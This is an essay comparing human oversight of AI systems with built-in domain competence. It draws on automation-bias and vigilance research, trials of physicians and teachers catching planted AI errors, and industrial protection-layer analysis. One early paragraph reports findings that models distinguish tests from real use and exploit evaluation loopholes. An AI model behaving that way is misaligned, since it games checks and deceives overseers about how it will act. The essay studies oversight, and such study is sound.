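# Human oversight or built-in domain competence: where the safety of AI systems should rest

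## Two ways to make an AI system safe

AI systems draft decisions on benefit claims, block bank payments, drive cars and write software, and all of them make mistakes. Anyone who deploys one has to decide how to keep its mistakes from causing harm. One way is to have a person check the output or take over when the system fails. The other is to make the system and the engineering around it good enough in its field to avoid the harm without that person. Most deployments use some of both, and the dispute is over which one safety should mainly depend on.

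### The terms

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve or decide before the system's output takes effect. In an example from the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), a benefits office uses AI to extract data from an applicant's documents, check it against other records and draft a resolution. An employee then decides and signs. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's fraud filter blocks a suspicious payment at once, and an analyst can later reverse the block.

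A **human fallback** is a person who takes over when the system fails or asks for help. A familiar example is a car that drives itself on the motorway while someone behind the wheel stays ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces the definition of this role from SAE J3016, the terminology standard for automated driving. The user must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond to the car's requests and to evident failures that occur without a request. This is demanding for someone who has had nothing to do for an hour.

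**Domain competence** is a system's ability to represent the hazards and rules of its field, predict what its actions will do, recognise its limits and reach a safe state by itself. For example, a driverless car in heavy snow must treat a child near the kerb as a hazard and a red light as a rule, and predict that braking hard on ice will make it skid. When snow covers its sensors, it must detect that it has left its operating domain (the stated conditions for its use), then move out of traffic and stop.

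A system can have some of these parts and lack others. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, so a car may handle the whole drive within its operating domain and still be unable to bring itself to safety after some failures. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often cannot judge their own limits reliably. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it an explicit way to stop or call someone. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky.

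Competence also does not guarantee good aims. A system that predicts consequences well can use that ability to get around a check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Such a model could pass a test in its field and still behave differently in real use.

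### Why the person watching gets worse at it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is the related tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias led people to miss problems the machine had not flagged and to act on wrong advice. Both affected experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

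Attention also fades with time, even when nothing competes for it. In 1948 Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for rare, brief signals, and found that they detected fewer as the session went on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research since. The decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. Researchers still dispute what declines, and the remedy probably depends on the answer. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from noise, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking.

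The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge based an argument about design on these weaknesses in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator's two remaining jobs are to watch for failures of the automatic system and to take over when they happen.

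An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that the automation has kept them from using. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has spent months monitoring may have become inexperienced again, yet failures call for unusual actions and so require more skill than normal. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator facing a sudden failure does not have that time. She added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected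 to have.

Watching is no easier, because nobody can attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

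Both sides of the present dispute can find support in her recommendations. She recommended that plants keep their operators in practice, through simulators or a period of hands-on control in every shift. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training. But for failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

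*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants and cockpits, and how far it applies to AI is partly an open question. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. Users who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends the argument to skill, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already running. The difference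 is real, but much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own reports. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how oversight changes with ongoing use.

### Counting the harm that remains

A single formula puts the human safeguard and the built-in one on the same scale:

$$\text{remaining harm} = \text{decisions} \times \text{harmful-error rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})$$

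The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that a reviewer, human or automatic, stops. Three illustrative cases, each with 10,000 decisions:

| Harmful-error rate | Catch rate | Errors the system makes | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | 14% | 200 | 172 |
| 0.2% | no review | 20 | 20 |

A reviewer who stops 90% of a system's errors reduces harm as much as a tenfold improvement in the system would, but one who stops 14% does about as much as lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.72%, which hardly anyone would call a safeguard. The presence of a reviewer is therefore little evidence of safety until someone has measured how often the reviewer catches the system's mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language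 model gave them incorrect recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice it and be able to stop it. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear that it will turn out to be right. Some have no power to overrule it. When an algorithm set school grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

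The formula is crude because it gives every harmful error the same weight and ignores the correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns. It also makes the error rate and the catch rate look independent, when in practice they change together.

### Errors that two safeguards share

Suppose a person spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant spots 70%. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that the pair would miss only 6%. By this reasoning, even a mediocre second check is well worth adding. The multiplication is valid only if the person and the AI fail independently, and Radpour names correlated errors as the most dangerous case.

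Correlated errors are errors that two safeguards tend to miss together, so that adding the second helps less than its own catch rate suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two checkers with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. When it is zero, the formula reduces to the product of their error rates. The rate at which both are wrong can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and it reaches that ceiling when the worse checker also makes every mistake the better one makes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers are wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. For Radpour's laboratory the ceiling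 is 20%, at which point the AI adds nothing.

It is rarely safe to assume that errors are independent. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder for everybody. Amoei and colleagues report, for example, that the lesions radiologists find difficult in mammograms are also difficult for AI. They work through a hypothetical hospital audit in which clinicians err in 9.5% of cases, a model errs in 7.5%, and both err in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent. The clinicians are right in 90.5% of all cases but in only 80% of those where the model is wrong, so the catch rate in the formula for remaining harm is at most 80%.

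People do have one advantage as checkers of AI, which is that they make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, while the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. Using a second model from a different family does not obviously solve the problem of shared errors. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, which used the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between errors but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. Even a correlation of 0.3, roughly the level between people and models, would raise the share of hazards that both miss in Radpour's example from 6% to about 11.5%.

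The advantage also depends on people judging independently. Once a reviewer has seen the machine's answer, automation bias makes them more likely to make the same errors. The clinician's answer can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues describe 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial, in which the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. They therefore want clinicians to record a judgement before they see the model's.

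### Rare errors are harder to spot

Making an AI system better lowers its error rate, but it can also lower the share of errors that human overseers catch. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When targets fell from 50% of images to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe similar rises across a wide range of tasks. This happens mostly because people come to expect no target and demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they lose the ability to see it. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect as well, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. Feedback helps against fading vigilance but can make this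 problem worse, because a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches the searcher to keep giving them.

These experiments tested visual search, and reading contracts or code may differ. If the pattern holds, though, a test full of planted errors will overstate how many errors a reviewer catches in real work. If a system's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, the errors remaining after review of 10,000 decisions drop from 20 to 6. Had the catch rate stayed at 90%, only 2 would remain. Improving the system still reduces the remaining errors, but by less than the formula predicts when the catch rate is held fixed.

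### Three positions

Those who would rely mainly on people want someone with the skill, time and authority to overrule the system. They think training, breaks and better interfaces can reduce fatigue and loss of practice. Those who would rely mainly on the system's competence think that effort does more good when it goes into reducing errors and giving the system a dependable safe state. They can cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government oversight policies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Green concluded people largely cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. Others, including the software-assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, would rely on engineered checks. They would leave the model untrusted and surround it with runtime guards, separate components that check each proposed action and can block or replace it.

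## Experiments in which experts checked an AI that was wrong

Researchers can measure how often experts catch an AI's errors by planting errors in its output and counting how many the experts correct. In 2025 and 2026, four research groups did this with physicians and teachers. In each case, the experts let through many errors they had the information to correct. Researchers still dispute why, and the remedies tried so far have had mixed results.

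The idea behind these experiments comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people in simulated cockpits whose automated aids sometimes failed. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to seek other evidence or to use all the information they have. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act without a prompt). The experiments below mainly test for errors of commission.

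### Physicians who could consult a flawed adviser

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran the trial of AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference works. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained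 doctors should be able to identify.

Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors. The raw gap is 11.6 points, and the paper reports an effect of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' leading diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, a raw gap of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3. The "14 to 18 points" in later accounts refers to the two adjusted figures.

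The averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the cases in the treatment group had no planted error. If the averages cover all six cases, and the physicians did as well as the control group on the three sound ones, they scored about 62% on the three flawed cases, 23 points below the control group (28 on the adjusted figure). Reading the advice was also optional. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

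The overall score largely repeats the score for the leading diagnosis. In the registry record, the best leading diagnosis is worth 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9, and every other item at most 1, so a physician who adopts a wrong diagnosis loses most of the marks for the case. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best leading diagnosis only 2 points.

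The trial was small, with 22 physicians in each group. Training did not remove the problem, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much it helped. Nobody worked without AI advice, so it is also unclear whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

### An AI that got worse during the session

A trial of heart-sound diagnosis fills the second gap. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with an AI recommendation for every recording. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96%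 accurate, but wrote its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify the sound first and could then revise their answer, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. The researchers expected this to help people resist wrong advice.

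Accuracy with advice fell from 81% in the first block, already below the AI's 90%, to 58% in the last. The decide-first group's initial, unaided answers showed no significant decline, so the sounds had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. They rejected some of its wrong recommendations but accepted others, and so gave wrong answers where they would have been right on their own.

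Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the share of correct answers, 58%, was also the share of errors caught. That is a poor result, since there were only two possible answers and tossing a coin would have caught 50%.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the decide-first group, people's confidence in their own unaided answers also fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a system advertised as 96% accurate began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

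Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, the decide-first group got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%, the reverse of the prediction. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, too small to establish that deciding first does harm. Results from other studies are mixed. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave an initial interpretation before they saw any AI feedback, and wrong feedback still lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

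These findings are consistent if deciding first keeps the AI from influencing a clinician's first answer but not the final one. In the heart-sound trial, the unaided answers stayed steady while the AI failed, so a hospital that logged them and compared them with the AI's would have seen disagreements increase. The trial's procedure let the same person revise the answer, and nobody looked at the disagreement. Amoei and colleagues' proposal that clinicians record a judgement before they see the model's is therefore more promising if someone other than the clinician uses the record. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, who see many cases at once, are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

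All participants in the trial went through the blocks in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of order from that of falling reliability, although their steady unaided accuracy is evidence against simple fatigue. The last block also changed two things at once. Few real systems fall from 90% reliability to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline would probably be harder to notice.

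### Learning from what happens to patients

A physician who misses an AI's error in one case might still notice, over many patients, that its advice does not match their outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Participants decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the participant saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

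The correct measure of how well the drug works is the difference it makes to recovery:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{untreated})$$

At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
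| Recovery if treated / untreated | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients with the unfavourable label. In the second, they concluded that an ineffective drug worked, and that it worked better in the group the AI had picked out.

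Part of the explanation is that the participants' own choices determined what they could learn. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left three untreated patients for comparison. Scarce evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment a typical participant treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. On average, about 8 of the treated patients and 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered, which is the same rate, but participants still gave the drug an average rating of 47.

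Vinas and colleagues think three habits combined: participants accepted the AI's label by default, gave the drug mostly where they expected it to work, and inferred a cause when treatment and recovery were both frequent. The third habit can mislead people even without AI. Neither participants' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

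The task deliberately left out patient histories, other treatments and any information on whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow tested classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible when the protocols are good. The doctors in the experiments did not use contrary evidence from 60 patients, but the results do not show how long a clinic with records, colleagues and statisticians would take to find the fault.

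### Warnings, and signals about the case at hand

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, which reports three experiments with students and online volunteers, not physicians. Participants classified 60 images of tissue by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI gave wrong advice on all ten images that had a 60/40 split between the colours, and right advice on the rest. The table shows the share of those ten images that participants misclassified with the AI switched on, and the share misclassified by a group that never had AI advice.

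| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 2: 198 volunteers, general warning | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| 3: 243 volunteers, same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the warning roughly halved the errors. In the third, the same message as in the second made no significant difference, and both groups with AI advice did far worse than people who had none. Wording may matter too. Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, rather than that 20% were wrong, and misclassified 20% of the images. This error rate was between those of the other two groups and not reliably different from either.

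The warning did have a lasting effect. After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, people who had worked with it without a warning still made its mistake in 24% of the relevant images. People who had been warned made it in 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6% among people who had never had the AI's advice.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI advice reported noticing errors. They put the error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 16.7%, but still followed the wrong advice. Knowing the error rate gives a reviewer a reason to be careful in general, but doesn't help them decide which recommendation to reject. This may be why clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports.

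A signal about the individual case might do better. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for every case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

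That is the most encouraging result for human review in these experiments, although the true gain could be anywhere from slight to large. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light is also an automatic check, so some of the credit belongs to the engineering around the physician. The three models may share the first model's errors, and physicians who come to rely on the light may look less closely.

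### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the first Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. They argue that a mistaken colleague might have misled a physician just as badly, and that "automation bias" is therefore the wrong name. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness varied. The heart-sound trial and the two experiments on learning have the same limitation. In fact, Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among lay people in a version of their task that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI.

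The objection has little bearing on whether physicians stop an AI's errors, since the errors got through whatever the reason, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If people defer to machines in particular, courses on AI or a different presentation of its advice might correct that. If any plausible wrong answer misleads them, it would be more useful to show them fewer wrong answers or to get a judgement from someone who has not seen those answers.

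To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the source of the advice and its correctness independently. Writing $A$ for the experts' accuracy in each condition:

$$\text{machine effect} = (A_{\text{AI, right}} - A_{\text{AI, wrong}}) - (A_{\text{human, right}} - A_{\text{human, wrong}})$$

The Qazi trial estimated the first bracket. If the second bracket is just as large, the machine effect is zero and Zwaan and colleagues are right.

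*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested only wrong advice. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece marked one piece of student work in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

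When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers missed the correct mark by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county raises it to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, which is the paper's headline figure. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with a supposed colleague and 1.81 with a supposed AI, with no significant difference. However, the estimate for lenient suggestions is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions.

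Only the label differed, so the extra error on harsh marks must come from it, and the objection cannot fully explain the result. But most of the error occurred without any mention of AI. Teachers' marks were off by almost 1.4 points when they thought they were correcting a colleague, and the AI label added 0.2 or 0.3. No group worked without a suggestion, so some of the 1.4 points may be ordinary disagreement about marks. Even so, the results suggest that wrong information causes most of the error whatever its source, and that an AI label can add to it in some circumstances.

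The difficulty of the task cannot explain these results, because the teachers only had to count the correct answers on the list. The experiment tested their willingness to overrule a mark that they could see was wrong. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence in an AI, and their statistical analysis attributes much of the effect to perceived ability. That part of the paper is weaker, because the teachers rated the grader only after they had given their own mark. In both scenarios they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant.

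The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between subgroups are uncertain, but they do not support the hope that people who know the technology well will check it best. Megalokonomou is now developing a course on oversight, and says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to learn how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

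In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked for their decisions before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some saw an AI prediction, and others saw a dipstick test result that was equally accurate. This design separates the effect of the AI label from the effect of the information, but it compares an AI with a familiar instrument rather than with a colleague.

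Experts can also give an AI's predictions too little weight, as professional radiologists did in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information when they were not. Reviewers like these may stop more of an AI's errors but also overturn more of its correct answers. A general tendency to defer to machines would not predict this underweighting, so the weight an expert gives an AI probably depends on the task, what the expert already knows and what the AI recommends.

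### From planted errors to ordinary work

Because researchers planted the errors at random, they can be confident that the wrong advice caused the fall in accuracy. The size of the fall is harder to generalize to a hospital or a school, partly because the AI in these experiments was wrong so often. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by $d$ points in the cases where it is given, and it is given in a share $e$ of all cases, the average loss is $e \times d$. With the 23 points estimated above from the first Qazi trial, the average loss is 11.6 points when half of the advice is wrong and about half a point when 2% is. This calculation leaves out the benefit of correct advice. In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about three quarters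 of cases.

The loss on a case with wrong advice is the more useful figure, but it may also change with the error rate, as misses did in the experiments on visual search. A record of good advice may make reviewers less careful too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and to 46% among the most experienced. An AI used in a hospital may build credibility over thousands of cases rather than ten.

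Researchers who test expert reviewers need cases with a clear right answer, and they often want errors that an expert could recognise. If the system's mistakes in real use fall on cases that reviewers also find hard, such errors will make reviewers look better than they are.

Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they would in practice. Physicians at work can examine the patient, order a test, ask a colleague or change their mind the next day, and they are accountable for the result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient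 with the notes of those who did not, and a statistical classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not count the chatbot's errors or how many of them the physicians corrected, so it does not give a catch rate.

The closest available figure for how often clinicians catch a machine's errors in ordinary practice comes from an older technology. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. They therefore caught about three quarters of the errors, which is better than most of the experiments would suggest, but the figure covers only one machine and one kind of error. Getting an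 equivalent figure for a language model would require finding the model's own mistakes in clinical use and tracing how physicians responded to each one.

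## Industrial plants: how much an operator's response is allowed to count

A hospital can use an AI system without knowing what share of the system's errors clinicians catch, but chemical engineers must estimate in advance how reliable an operator will be. That estimate determines how much other protection a plant needs. British guidance normally lets engineers assume that an operator will respond successfully to an alarm at most nine times in ten. Nuclear regulators are stricter and expect a reactor to stay safe for about half an hour without the operator's help.

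Much of the British guidance on fuel tanks followed the explosion at the Buncefield depot, north of London, in December 2005. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a storage tank before the vapour ignited. The tank's automatic cut-off switch did not work, and the firm that installed and maintained it had not understood its design. A joint group of regulators and companies later wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which explains how to calculate whether a tank has enough protection.

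### Layer-of-protection analysis

In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst picks one harmful outcome, such as an overflow that explodes, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a stuck gauge or a valve opened to the wrong tank. The analyst then assigns each event a frequency. For a human slip, this is the number of times people do the task each year multiplied by the chance of error, so a weekly task with a 1% error rate produces 0.52 slips a year.

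The analyst then lists the protection layers that could stop each event from causing the outcome, and gives each one a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The expected frequency of the outcome is

$$f = \sum_i f_i \prod_m E_{im} \prod_j \text{PFD}_{ij} \prod_k M_{ik}$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of initiating event $i$. The $E$ terms are the probabilities of any conditions that must hold for the event to be dangerous, and the $M$ terms cover what happens afterwards, such as the chance that the vapour ignites or that someone is nearby. The analyst compares $f$ with a target. If $f$ is too high, the gap determines how reliable an additional layer must be.

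This is the earlier formula for remaining harm, with more layers and a target. The number of decisions multiplied by the harmful-error rate gives the frequency of initiating events, and a reviewer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is one minus the catch rate.

A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the outcome by itself, it is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and the plant can audit it. An alarm alone does not count, because someone has to respond to it and something has to stop the flow.

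### The credit for answering an alarm

The fuel-storage guidance lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary alarm and its operator, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. It takes this limit from BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard IEC 61511. Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) use the same figure. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a larger claim only if the whole arrangement, including the operator, meets the standard's requirements for a safety instrumented system. Even then, the fuel-storage guidance does not allow a claim to the standard's second reliability grade, which begins at a hundredfold reduction.

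The tenfold credit applies only if the alarm uses a different sensor from the one whose failure caused the problem, and the operator can stop the flow without relying on the failed equipment. Someone must always be present to respond. The alarm must have high priority and clearly indicate the hazard, and operators must have written instructions and regular practice.

Operators also need enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the accident becomes unavoidable. The guidance converts this time into space in the tank. In one example, a 20-metre tank fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An operator who needs five minutes to stop the flow lets in another 100 cubic metres, so the alarm has to sound 20 centimetres below the level that triggers the automatic shutdown. The shutdown needs two minutes, during which the level rises another 8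 centimetres. Another company, whose tank had no automatic shutdown, timed its operators in emergency exercises and then allowed a cautious ten minutes.

### A worked example

Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years if nothing intervened, and every overfill would kill someone. The target here is one fatal accident in 10,000 years, the highest frequency the guidance lists as tolerable. The automatic shutdown has a PFD of 0.01.

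| Protection | Overfills per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator answering an alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

With only the operator, the tank overfills 100 times as often as the target allows. Adding the shutdown just meets the target, and the operator is still needed because the shutdown alone would miss it by a factor of ten. Even then, the owner may have more to do. Under the guidance, the risk of an accident that would kill two to ten people is broadly acceptable only below one in a million per year. Above that, the owner must show that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable. A real analysis would also allow for overfills that never ignite.

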